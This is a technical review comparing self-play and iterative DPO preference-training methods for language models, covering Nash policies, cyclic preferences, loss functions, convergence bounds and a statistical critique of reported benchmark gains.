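Munos and colleagues constructed a case in which maximizing average score and maximizing win rate lead to different policies, even though a single score explains every preference. Three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that ratio earns an average score of 0.73, more than always giving the third, but the third answer beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. The mixture's average comes from the second answer's high score, but the mixture gives that answer only a third of the time, and a wide margin raises the win rate less than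 it raises the average score.

SPPO has no penalty tied to a fixed reference policy, but stopping after a few rounds has a similar effect. After $T$ exact rounds, SPPO has multiplied each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on the sum of that answer's win rates. Iterative DPO, if each round takes the latest policy as its reference, has multiplied it by a factor that depends on $T$ times the answer's score. Both methods approach the highest-scoring answer, but theory does not predict which will be ahead on a benchmark after three rounds.

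### A cycle of three answers

Now suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. No set of scores can produce these preferences. The Nash policy gives A with probability 0.375, B with 0.125 and C with 0.5. Against that mixture, A wins

$$0.375 \times 0.5 + 0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$$

of its comparisons, and the same sum for B and C also comes to one half. No policy can do better against it.

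Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs gives a very different ranking:

| Answer | Win rate against a uniform mixture | Fitted score | Nash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.41 | 0.375 |
| B | 47% | −0.14 | 0.125 |
| C | 43% | −0.28 | 0.5 |

A ranks first because it beats B so heavily. The fitted scores imply that A beats C about 67% of the time, but it loses to C 60% of the time. A reward maximizer would always answer A, so it would lose to an opponent that always answers C.

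The Nash policy's advantage here is protection against the worst opponent. A policy that always answers A draws with the Nash policy when the two are compared directly. Against an opponent that always answers B, the policy that always answers A wins 90% of the time, while the Nash policy wins only 50%. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard both compare a model with one fixed opponent, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a Nash policy to score highest on them, even when preferences are cyclic.

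Munos and colleagues also defend the Nash policy on the grounds that people disagree. Their example has three groups of people. One prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. A reward maximizer always gives answer 1 if the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and always gives answer 2 if it is slightly larger. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases. This is an advantage for a developer who wants answers to reflect a divided population, though a benchmark with a single judge would not detect it.

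### What iterative DPO does with the cycle

The reward maximizer above relies on scores fitted once, to a uniform mixture of answers. Iterative DPO draws new answers every round, and this changes the result. Munos and colleagues proved that if Bradley-Terry scores $r^\pi$ are the best fit to pairs drawn from a policy $\pi$, they reproduce every answer's win rate against that policy:

$$P(y \succ \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\sigma\big(r^\pi(y) - r^\pi(y')\big)\big]$$

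This holds even for cyclic preferences. The scores can be wrong about individual pairs, as with A and C, but the averages are correct.

The DPO loss fits such scores implicitly. One round of DPO should therefore rank answers by their win rate against the current policy, provided that pairs are sampled at random from that policy, labels are drawn with the preference model's probabilities, and there is enough data. SPPO ranks answers by the same quantity but differs in how much it changes each answer's probability.

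Training on the best and worst of several answers has much the same effect. Suppose the policy has come to favor A, and five samples contain four copies of A and one of C. C's estimated win rate is $(4 \times 0.6 + 0.5)/5 = 0.58$, and each A's is $(4 \times 0.5 + 0.4)/5 = 0.48$. C becomes the winner and A the loser in both iterative DPO and SPPO. A loop with a fixed reward model would keep choosing A, because A's score would stay above C's in every round. Cycling therefore depends on whether the ranker is a preference model or a fixed reward model, and iterative DPO can use either.

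Either method may fail to settle on the Nash policy. Once C is common, B starts to win, and then A again. With a uniform starting policy and the step size of 1,000 that Wu and colleagues used, SPPO's exact update rule produces almost only A after the first two rounds and almost only C after the third. B beats that final policy 80% of the time. Real training moves the policy much less than the exact rule would, so this example illustrates the dynamics but does not predict experimental results.

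Both methods also depend on sampling the relevant answers. If the policy gives C only 1% of the time, five samples per prompt include it for about 5% of prompts, and neither method can learn from the other 95% that C beats A. Drawing more samples per prompt would help both.

The two families overlap in at least one case. Rosset and colleagues designed Direct Nash Optimization (2024) to find a Nash policy, but their practical version uses the DPO loss. Zhang and colleagues describe that version as online DPO.

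### How often preferences are cyclic

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each with a strict ranking of three answers, in which the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies how likely such cycles are for a given number of labelers and answers. In its simplest model, every labeler chooses a ranking at random. For three labelers and three answers, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. The paper also analyzes a less restrictive model in which some answers tend to rank higher than others.

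Language models that act as judges show similar rates. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o's judgments formed a cycle in 4.7% of testable triples, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Judging by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

Random error could explain all of these rates, in which case a policy that adapted to the cycles would be fitting noise. If three answers have a true order and a judge independently gets each comparison right with probability $q$, the chance of a cycle is $q(1-q)$. An error rate of 5% gives cycles in 4.75% of triples, close to GPT-4o's figure, and an error rate of 19% gives about 15%.

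*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It finds fewer violations of transitivity when it averages over the judge's possible verdicts, which should cancel some of the noise, than when it takes the most likely verdict. With averaging, GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, a preference dataset, had a violation rate of 2.0%. GPT-4o was also more consistent than the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. But pairwise judges that reasoned step by step were more accurate and less consistent, which is hard to explain if noise is the only cause.

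Another possible cause is that one model contains several consistent preference orderings and uses different ones at different times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for this view. The cycles would then resemble those in the preferences of a divided group of people, and the Nash policy would be responding to real disagreement among the orderings.

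Violation rates from different papers are not always comparable. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback, the source of SPPO's prompts. It counts a violation whenever A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, so a tie between A and C would also count.

These measurements concern general-purpose judges, and there is less evidence about the small preference models that supply training labels. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, trained a 2-billion-parameter preference model and reported that it behaved non-transitively. Policies trained with MPO beat the reference policy 70 to 72% of the time, slightly less than the 73% for policies trained with Nash-MD, yet they beat the Nash-MD policies 51 to 54% of the time. These results do not form a cycle, because MPO beat Nash-MD and both beat the reference policy.

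Even a cycle between policies would not have proved that the preferences between answers were cyclic. Munos and colleagues show this with an example in which the answers are numbers and the higher number always wins. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second five times out of nine, the second beats the third equally often, and so does the third against the first. Yet a single score, the number itself, explains every comparison, and no policy can beat one that always answers 9. To find cycles between answers, an experimenter has to compare three answers to the same prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does this for triplets of models, one instruction at a time.

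Cycles also matter only among the best answers. If one answer beats all the others, the Nash policy always gives that answer, even if the others form cycles. The share of cyclic triples therefore probably overstates the advantage of seeking a Nash policy. INPO's reported gain over iterative DPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model must have some other cause, because cycles are impossible under such a model.

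### What each loss aims for on one pair

One such cause could be the loss. Besides DPO, SPPO and INPO, the comparison should include identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which fits a fixed margin by squared loss. As before, let $a$ and $b$ be the log-ratios of the winning and losing answers, multiplied by $\beta$. For a pair whose winner is certain, and leaving out INPO's penalty for moving away from the original policy, the losses are as follows, up to a constant factor:

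| Method | Loss on one pair | Where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(a-b)$ | Nowhere: it keeps falling as the gap grows |
| IPO | $(a-b-1)^2$ | A gap of 1 |
| INPO | $(a-b-\tfrac12)^2$ | A gap of ½ |
| SPPO | $(a-\tfrac12)^2+(b+\tfrac12)^2$ | $a=\tfrac12$ and $b=-\tfrac12$ |

IPO and INPO have the same form here, and halving $\beta$ in INPO's loss gives the same target as IPO's. Zhou and colleagues treat INPO as a minor modification of an online version of IPO and did not implement it separately. SPPO's loss is also closer to IPO's than it looks:

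$$\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(b+\tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac12\,(a-b-1)^2 + \tfrac12\,(a+b)^2$$

The first term on the right is half of IPO's loss. The second penalizes the model when both answers become more likely or both become less likely. It addresses the main weakness Wu and colleagues see in DPO, which is that the loss can fall while good answers become less likely. But this term comes from fitting each log-ratio separately and has no special connection with games. A developer could add it to the DPO loss without changing anything else.

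How much the shape of the loss matters depends on $\beta$. Suppose training has widened the gap between two raw log-ratios by 50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled gap is 5, and DPO pushes the answers apart with about 1% of its initial force. With $\beta = 0.001$, which corresponds to SPPO's step size of 1,000, the scaled gap is 0.05, and DPO retains about 98% of that force.

SPPO also does little at that step size to stop a good answer's probability from falling. If the winning answer's raw log-ratio falls by 50, SPPO pushes it up only 10% harder, so when $\beta$ is this small, the losses act almost alike until the log-ratios have moved by hundreds. An experiment that compares SPPO at $\eta = 1000$ with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ tests the difference in step size as much as the difference in method.

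Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also focus on the choice between squared and logistic loss in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. They describe preference training as a game between the policy and an implicit reward that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. In this account, iterative DPO minimizes a KL divergence, while SPPO and INPO minimize a mixed chi-squared divergence, a different measure of how far apart two distributions are. Only the chi-squared version keeps the implicit reward within fixed limits. This matches the table above, where the squared losses reach their minimum at a finite gap and the DPO loss has no minimum.

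Li and colleagues compared their squared loss with a logistic loss in a setting without a preference model, where the preferred answers came from a fine-tuning dataset and the rejected ones from the model being trained. After three rounds on Qwen3-4B, the squared loss scored higher on all four benchmarks, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. Their method also included a term that keeps each update small, so the shape of the loss may not explain the whole gain, but the gain was unrelated to cyclic preferences.

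SPPO weights pairs by the margin of victory, and this weighting doesn't depend on a game either. A reward model also supplies margins, so iterative DPO could weight pairs by them in either form of the loop.

### What three rounds can guarantee

Wu and colleagues point out that SPPO has a proven path to the Nash policy and iterative DPO does not. That guarantee says very little after three rounds. For $N$ answers that start out equally likely, the standard bound for SPPO's kind of update, at the best step size, is

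$$\max_{\pi}\,P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_T) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

where $\bar\pi_T$ is the average of the policies from $T$ rounds. With three answers and three rounds, the right side is 0.43, so the bound rules out only an opponent that beats the average policy more than 93% of the time. Lowering that figure to 55% takes 220 rounds. A language model has vastly more than three possible answers, which makes the bound weaker still. The theorem also requires a step size that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, whereas the experiments used 1,000.

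INPO has a guarantee of the same order for its average policy and a further one for its last policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{32\,C^2}{\tau^2\,(T+1)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the Nash policy of the game with the KL penalty, $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, and $C$ is at least one. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$. Win rates lie between zero and one, so the starting policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$ can be at most $1/(2\tau) = 5$. After three rounds the theorem bounds it by 640 at best. The bound falls below 5 only after about 640 rounds.

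The proof also assumes that updates are exact and that log-ratios to the reference policy stay within a fixed limit. Zhou and colleagues note that nobody has verified this limit for INPO. INPO's loss gives the right update on average only when its pairs are drawn at random from the current policy, but the experiments used the best and worst of eight answers for training.

The bounds describe the worst case, so a policy can still improve a great deal in three rounds even when they are loose. But it can do so without coming near the Nash policy, and loose bounds don't guarantee that it gets close. A gain after three rounds is therefore not evidence of convergence to the Nash policy.

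Newer theory has improved the rates. Zhou and colleagues propose EGPO, which computes a provisional policy, then updates the original policy by win rates against the provisional one. With exact win rates, the bound on the distance between its last policy and the penalized Nash policy shrinks by a constant factor at every update. In the game without a penalty, EGPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash policy after on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ updates, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for SPPO's average policy. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 100 updates versus 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

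Online mirror descent, the simpler method behind INPO, has a slower guaranteed convergence rate than EGPO, but in simulations with a strong enough penalty it converged about as fast. This suggests caution when comparing methods by their guaranteed rates.

These rates are measured in updates, but a comparison at equal budgets depends on sample complexity, the number of answers and preference queries needed. EGPO needs two steps for each update, so its advantage in updates overstates its advantage in samples. Zhou and colleagues list lower sample complexity among the problems still to solve, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues left a finite-sample analysis of INPO to future work. The 2026 guarantee from Li and colleagues is also stated in rounds, covers only an average policy, and assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy and reward exactly. None of these results shows that self-play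 needs fewer samples than iterative DPO to reach the same win rate.

### What more preference queries buy

If a judge returns only a winner, an answer's win rate estimated from $K$ independent comparisons has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{K}$. The same limit applies to a benchmark win rate measured on $K$ independent prompts. It is 22 percentage points for five comparisons, 10 for 25 and 5 for 100. If two answers have win rates near one half that differ by 10 points, each answer needs about 200 comparisons against independently drawn opponents for the difference to be twice its standard error.

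PairRM returns a probability, which removes the randomness of single votes but not the variation from sampling only a few opponents. Comparing all the answers against the same opponents, as SPPO does, cancels some of that variation when the aim is to rank the answers. Systematic errors remain. If a preference model overrates long answers, more queries make its estimates more precise but do not remove the bias.

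For a given number of queries, SPPO has more information about each pair than iterative DPO but is also more exposed to errors in it. DPO needs only to identify a good answer and a bad one, while SPPO also uses the size of the estimated win rate. In the earlier example, an answer that beats the others 90% of the time has a target log-ratio of 320. With four single votes, the standard error of that target would be about 120. The highest of five noisy estimates also tends to be too high. Zhang and colleagues give this sensitivity to noise as a reason for using only binary labels in INPO, and the test of SPPO with $K = 2$ by Wu and colleagues is relevant to how much precision SPPO needs.

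EGPO's analysis gives the clearest account of how queries and rounds trade off. When win rates are noisy, the bound on the distance to the penalized Nash policy falls towards a floor proportional to the variance of the estimates. More updates don't lower that floor, but doubling the number of independent comparisons behind each estimate halves it.

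## Comparisons run by the inventors of self-play methods

Theory does not predict a clear winner at equal budgets, so the evidence for self-play has to come from experiments. The methods' inventors ran the first experiments in 2024. Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with their own version of iterative DPO, and Zhang and colleagues compared INPO with another group's version. Rosset and colleagues reported high scores for a third method, DNO, in *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), but the version they trained is itself a form of iterative DPO.

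| Comparison | Equal | Different | Unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO and iterative DPO | Starting model, prompts, answers per prompt, ranker, selection rule, rounds | Loss | Number of tuning trials; epochs actually trained per round |
| INPO and iterative DPO | Starting model, ranker, recipe for sampling and selection | Loss, penalty for moving away from the original model, tuning | Any tuning of DPO; the score that decided INPO's step size |
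| DNO as trained and ordinary iterative DPO | Loss, fresh answers in every round | GPT-4 answers among the candidates, GPT-4 as ranker, a minimum margin, reuse of old pairs | How DNO's best score divides among these differences |

### SPPO against iterative DPO

Wu and colleagues ran the most closely matched of these comparisons. Both methods started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and trained for three rounds on the best and worst of five answers, with PairRM as the ranker. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

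| Round | SPPO | Iterative DPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.79 | 23.81 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 26.89 | 24.23 | 2.66 |
| 3 | 28.53 | 22.30 | 6.23 |

The two methods do not clearly differ after one round. The standard error of the gap is about 2.1 points by the unpaired formula, more than twice the gap. The first round is also the best test of the loss alone, because both methods train on answers from the same starting model. From the second round on, each method samples from the policy it has just trained, so the training data differ as well as the loss.

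Most of the final gap therefore appears after the first round, and part of it comes from DPO's decline. Between the first and third rounds, SPPO gained 3.74 points and DPO lost 1.51. DPO scored highest after two rounds, and a developer who noticed the decline would keep that version. Rosset and colleagues suggest doing this for their own method, using validation data to pick the best policy from all rounds. The three-round SPPO model leads the two-round DPO model by 4.30 points, but the DPO model used a third fewer samples and preference queries.

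Choosing DPO's best round by its AlpacaEval score slightly overstates DPO's performance, since the best of three noisy scores tends to be too high. A fair comparison would use prompts outside AlpacaEval to choose the round for both methods. SPPO improved in every round, so its third round would probably still be chosen.

SPPO's lead of 4.30 points is about twice the unpaired standard error of 2.2. A paired analysis might cut that error to about 1.6, but one point of variation between training runs would raise it to 2.1. The result favors SPPO, though a few more runs of each method could change the estimate a good deal.

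It is unclear why DPO got worse. Errors in PairRM can't be the whole explanation, because SPPO learned from the same ranker and kept improving. The DPO loss has no finite target, so it may have pushed the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers too far apart. A learning rate that suited the first round may also have been too high for the third. A DPO checkpoint that the company Snorkel trained with PairRM scored higher than any of these three rounds, which suggests that the DPO baseline could have been stronger.

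### The result with PairRM as judge

Wu and colleagues also compared the trained models directly, using PairRM, the ranker from training, as the judge. This test included iterative IPO as a third method, and IPO beat SPPO in the last round.

SPPO is meant to reach the Nash policy under PairRM's preferences, and IPO should not be able to beat that policy. Unless IPO's win was due to sampling error, SPPO's third policy was not a Nash policy, even though it scored higher than IPO on AlpacaEval.

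One possible explanation is that PairRM rewards some feature of answers, such as length, more than AlpacaEval's length-controlled score does, and that IPO exploited this feature more than SPPO did. SPPO's advantage on AlpacaEval would then come partly from fitting PairRM less closely. That helps when the ranker has flaws, but a developer might get the same benefit from IPO or DPO by taking smaller steps or stopping earlier. An experimenter could test this by saving many checkpoints from each method and comparing the AlpacaEval scores of checkpoints with equal win rates under PairRM.

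### INPO with two kinds of ranker

Zhang and colleagues started from a Llama-3-8B model that had been fine-tuned on example answers but had no preference training. They trained it for three rounds, each with new prompts, on the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt. They ran both INPO and iterative DPO with each of two rankers, a preference model and a Bradley-Terry reward model, so the two methods can be compared using the same ranker.

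| Ranker | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Preference model | Iterative DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| Preference model | INPO without penalty | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| Preference model | INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |
| Reward model | Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Reward model | INPO without penalty | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
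| Reward model | INPO | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |

With the preference model, INPO scores 14.1 points higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval and 8.2 points higher on Arena-Hard. The unpaired standard errors are about 2.4 and 3.0 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain either gap. The differences on MT-Bench are too small to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the strong results of INPO and SPPO to general preferences, which a single score need not explain. The runs with the reward model are a good test of this explanation because preference cycles are impossible under a reward model. INPO still leads in these runs, by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard, so its advantage there must come from the loss, the penalty for moving away from the original model, or tuning.

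INPO with the reward model also beats iterative DPO with the preference model, by 9.1 points on AlpacaEval and 5.1 on Arena-Hard, although only the preference model can represent cyclic preferences.

General preferences could still add a further benefit, in which case INPO's lead should be larger with the preference model than with the reward model. The lead is 4.8 points larger on AlpacaEval but 2.3 points smaller on Arena-Hard. Each of these differences combines four scores, so their unpaired standard errors are large, at about 3.3 and 4.1 points. The data are compatible with a moderate benefit from general preferences and with none.

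Zhang and colleagues also argue that the better results with the preference model show that dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption matters. But they note that preference models do better than reward models on RewardBench, which tests how well rankers identify the better answer, and a more accurate ranker should help any method, whether or not people's preferences form cycles. Switching to the preference model raised iterative DPO's score on Arena-Hard by 5.4 points and INPO's by 3.1, although on AlpacaEval DPO gained only 0.2 and INPO gained 5.0. The knockout tournament that picks the training pairs would also hide many of the cycles that a preference model can represent.

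### How much the penalty contributes

When Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty by setting its coefficient $\tau$ to zero, scores fell by 1.0 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and by 1.1 to 1.3 on Arena-Hard. The penalty therefore accounts for 7% to 24% of INPO's lead over iterative DPO, depending on the ranker and the benchmark. These percentages may slightly overstate its value, because Zhang and colleagues do not mention retuning the step size without the penalty.

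The penalty works by blending the original policy into the reference for INPO's log-ratios. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau$ to a third of the step-size parameter $\eta$, which gives the original policy a weight of one third. Each round then starts from a reference that lies a third of the way back towards the original model. Suppose every round widens the gap between good and bad answers by the same amount $s$, measured in log-probability from that reference. After three rounds, the total is

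$$s\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{4}{9}\right) \approx 2.1\,s$$

compared with $3s$ without the penalty. The model moves about 30% less far overall. A similar effect might be available in iterative DPO, for example by blending its reference policy in the same way.

Without the penalty, INPO's loss has the same form as iterative IPO's, which makes the two papers' results hard to reconcile. Wu and colleagues found that SPPO outperformed iterative IPO on the benchmarks judged by GPT-4. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a loss of the IPO form scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval, almost nine points above SPPO. The two groups used different starting models and rankers, which may explain part of the reversal, and tuning may explain much of the rest. Neither paper's ranking of the losses seems to hold under the other's conditions.

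### Step size and tuning

For INPO, Zhang and colleagues tried five values of $\eta$. They report no such search for iterative DPO. INPO's loss aims for a gap of $1/(2\eta)$ between the log-ratios of the winning and losing answers, so the search covered a very wide range of targets:

| η | Target gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.0075 | 67 |
| 0.005 (chosen) | 100 |
| 0.002 | 250 |

With a target of 100, INPO pushes pairs apart for much longer than DPO does at common settings. When the gap reaches 50, INPO's squared loss still pushes half as hard as it did at the start, while DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier example, has almost stopped pushing. DPO would need a $\beta$ of about 0.02 to keep half its initial force at that gap. A search over five values of $\beta$, including some this small, would show how much of INPO's lead comes from longer pushing.

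Luck in the search is a smaller concern. If five equally good settings had scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best would on average be 1.7 points above their mean, much less than INPO's lead of 9.3 points in the AlpacaEval runs with a reward model. But the settings probably differed in quality, and finding a better one could have raised the score much more than luck would. Zhang and colleagues do not report the scores for the other four values or which data they used to choose among the five.

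The other budgets look well matched, because both methods follow the same recipe for sampling, ranking and selection.

### A second starting model

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that its developers had already trained on preferences. INPO still led, but by a smaller margin.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Score before training | Iterative DPO | INPO | INPO's lead |
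|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | No preference training | 16.0 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 14.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Instruct | 24.8 | 35.4 | 41.8 | 6.4 |
| Arena-Hard | No preference training | 10.2 | 29.6 | 37.8 | 8.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Instruct | 21.2 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 5.4 |

From the Instruct model, the lead on AlpacaEval is about 2.6 unpaired standard errors. The lead on Arena-Hard is only about 1.7.

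Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Instruct model had less room to improve because of its earlier training. This fits INPO, which gained 26.6 points on AlpacaEval from the first model and 17.0 from the Instruct model. It fits DPO less well, because DPO's gain fell only from 12.5 points to 10.6. INPO also finished at nearly the same AlpacaEval score from both models, while DPO finished 6.9 points higher when it started from the Instruct model.

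One would expect this pattern if both methods were approaching a limit of around 42%, set by the prompts and the ranker, and DPO was approaching it more slowly. A larger step or a few more rounds might then close much of the gap. The Arena-Hard scores support this idea less, since INPO's final score there rose by 4.7 points with the better starting model. Testing it would require little more than running iterative DPO for longer.

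INPO's absolute scores are less informative than its lead over DPO. Zhang and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model outscored several much larger ones on AlpacaEval, including Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at 34.4%. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) caution against drawing strong conclusions from such results. They cite SimPO, a 2024 method that trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and assumes that a single score for each response explains them. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO reached 44.7%, compared with INPO's 41.8% from the same model. This doesn't show that SimPO is better, because the training data and rankers differed, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct can evidently reach a high score without game-theoretic training.

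The methods differ little on academic tests. Zhang and colleagues averaged six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following. Starting from the model without preference training, INPO averaged 60.0 and iterative DPO 58.8. INPO led by just over four points on both IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common falsehoods. On each of the other four benchmarks, the two methods were within a point of each other. Starting from the Instruct model, INPO averaged 57.9 and DPO 57.2, compared with 57.8 before further training. A model can therefore improve greatly in GPT-4 Turbo's judgment while its scores on these benchmarks barely change.

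### What DNO trains

Rosset and colleagues present DNO in two versions. In the theoretical version, the reward of an answer is its win rate against the current policy, $r_t(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t)$, as in SPPO. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $a$ and $b$ be their log-ratios, scaled as before. The loss is then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DNO}} = -z\,\log\sigma(a-b) - (1-z)\,\log\sigma(b-a), \qquad z = \sigma\big(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2)\big)$$

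If the first answer beats the current policy 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, then $z = \sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is lowest when $a - b = 0.8$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target gap cannot exceed 1, and this version has a finite target, like IPO and INPO.

The version that Rosset and colleagues trained is simpler. They write that it needs only "a properly implemented iterative DPO-like contrastive learning algorithm". One round goes like this:

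1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy, and add an answer from a stronger model, the teacher.
2. Have a strong model rate all the answers.
3. Form pairs whose ratings differ by at least a set margin, and mix in some pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference.

The last step sets $z$ to one, which removes the finite target. The minimum margin is meant to justify this, because a pair that differs greatly in quality should have a $z$ close to one. But even in the example above, with win rates of 90% and 10%, $z$ is only 0.69. Raising it to 0.99 requires multiplying the win rates by almost six. Tsai and colleagues explain that the approximation relies on this kind of rescaling.

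The ratings also weaken the method's connection to the self-play game. If the annotator applies the same rubric in every round, an answer keeps roughly the same rating however the policy changes. The loop then behaves like iterative DPO with a fixed reward model and cannot respond to cycles in the preferences.

Some of the theory supports careful iterative DPO at least as much as it supports a different method. Rosset and colleagues show that the exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time, and they consider large batches of fresh answers essential to getting close to that update. Their analysis of sampling errors also favors answers from the current policy or one close to it. Iterative DPO already uses large batches of answers from the current policy.

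### What DNO's gains measure

Wu and colleagues describe DNO's practical version as iterative DPO with GPT-4 as the judge and GPT-4's answers added to the training data. By that description, its scores reflect both repeated preference training and access to a much stronger model. In the largest run, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the added answers and ranked the candidates, and it is also the benchmark's standard baseline and judge.

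SPPO's best score with a 7-billion-parameter model was 28.53%, but it used only the small PairRM as a ranker and no answers from a stronger model. DNO's largest run also lasted six rounds, compared with SPPO's three, and used roughly ten times as many prompts. The difference of four or five points between them is therefore very weak evidence about their losses. DNO's score does show that the DPO loss can produce scores well above those of Wu and colleagues' DPO baseline with much better data and more of it.

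In 2024, Tsai and colleagues independently re-implemented the practical version of the recipe and trained two chat models for three rounds, with GPT-4o as teacher and annotator. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as opponent and judge, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and that of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

In separate runs, they removed parts of the procedure. Leaving out the teacher's answers, leaving out the pairs from earlier rounds, or keeping only the pairs in which the teacher's answer won each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. Changing the number of sampled answers had a much smaller effect. The teacher's answers therefore matter a great deal, but the model does not learn only by imitating them, because discarding the pairs in which its own answer won also lowered the score. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact order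 of the effects is uncertain.

Using one model as both teacher and judge can also inflate the scores. Tsai and colleagues cite 2026 research on preference leakage, the tendency of a judge to favor models trained on data from a related model. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge had produced the data, and 3 to 9% when the judge and the model that produced the data were different models from the same family. In DNO's largest run and the main runs by Tsai and colleagues, the judge had also produced the training data.

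Changing the annotator gives a rough idea of how much of the gain is independent of the judge. When Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as annotator with a larger open model from the same family as the one they were training, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%. The remaining gains were about 8 and 10 points, according to a judge that had not supplied the ratings. The rest could have been due to leakage or to GPT-4o being a better annotator.

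Ordinary training on the teacher's answers might also have achieved much of the same improvement. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that this explained most of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning from AI feedback in the systems they studied, which had first imitated a weaker model and then received feedback from a stronger one. Training directly on GPT-4's answers worked better. Tsai and colleagues did not train a model on GPT-4o's answers alone, so their experiments can't separate the value of the preference pairs from the value of the answers in them.

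## Comparisons in which SPPO and iterative DPO are both baselines

Inventors benefit from showing a large gap between their own method and older ones. Researchers promoting a third method have less at stake in the gap between SPPO and iterative DPO, because they only need to beat both. The measured gap between two methods can depend heavily on who runs the comparison. INPO led iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 14.1 and 6.4 points in its inventors' experiments, but by only 1.7 points when another group ran both as baselines, though with a different starting model and judge.

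Experimenters usually tune their own method more than the baselines, so SPPO and iterative DPO may both score below their potential, and not necessarily by the same amount. Experimenters also often copy a baseline's scores from an earlier paper, which adds no new evidence.

### SPPO in the INPO paper

Zhang and colleagues ran both SPPO and iterative DPO from two Llama-3-8B starting models. From the model without preference training, with the same preference model as ranker, SPPO scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval and iterative DPO scored 28.5, but SPPO trailed by 0.4 points on Arena-Hard and 0.03 on MT-Bench. From the Instruct model, SPPO led by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval, 0.8 on Arena-Hard and 0.07 on MT-Bench.

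Zhang and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with a reward model, and SPPO beats that version by 5.0 points on Arena-Hard. But replacing the reward model with the preference model raises iterative DPO's score by 5.4 points, so none of SPPO's lead is evidence for self-play.

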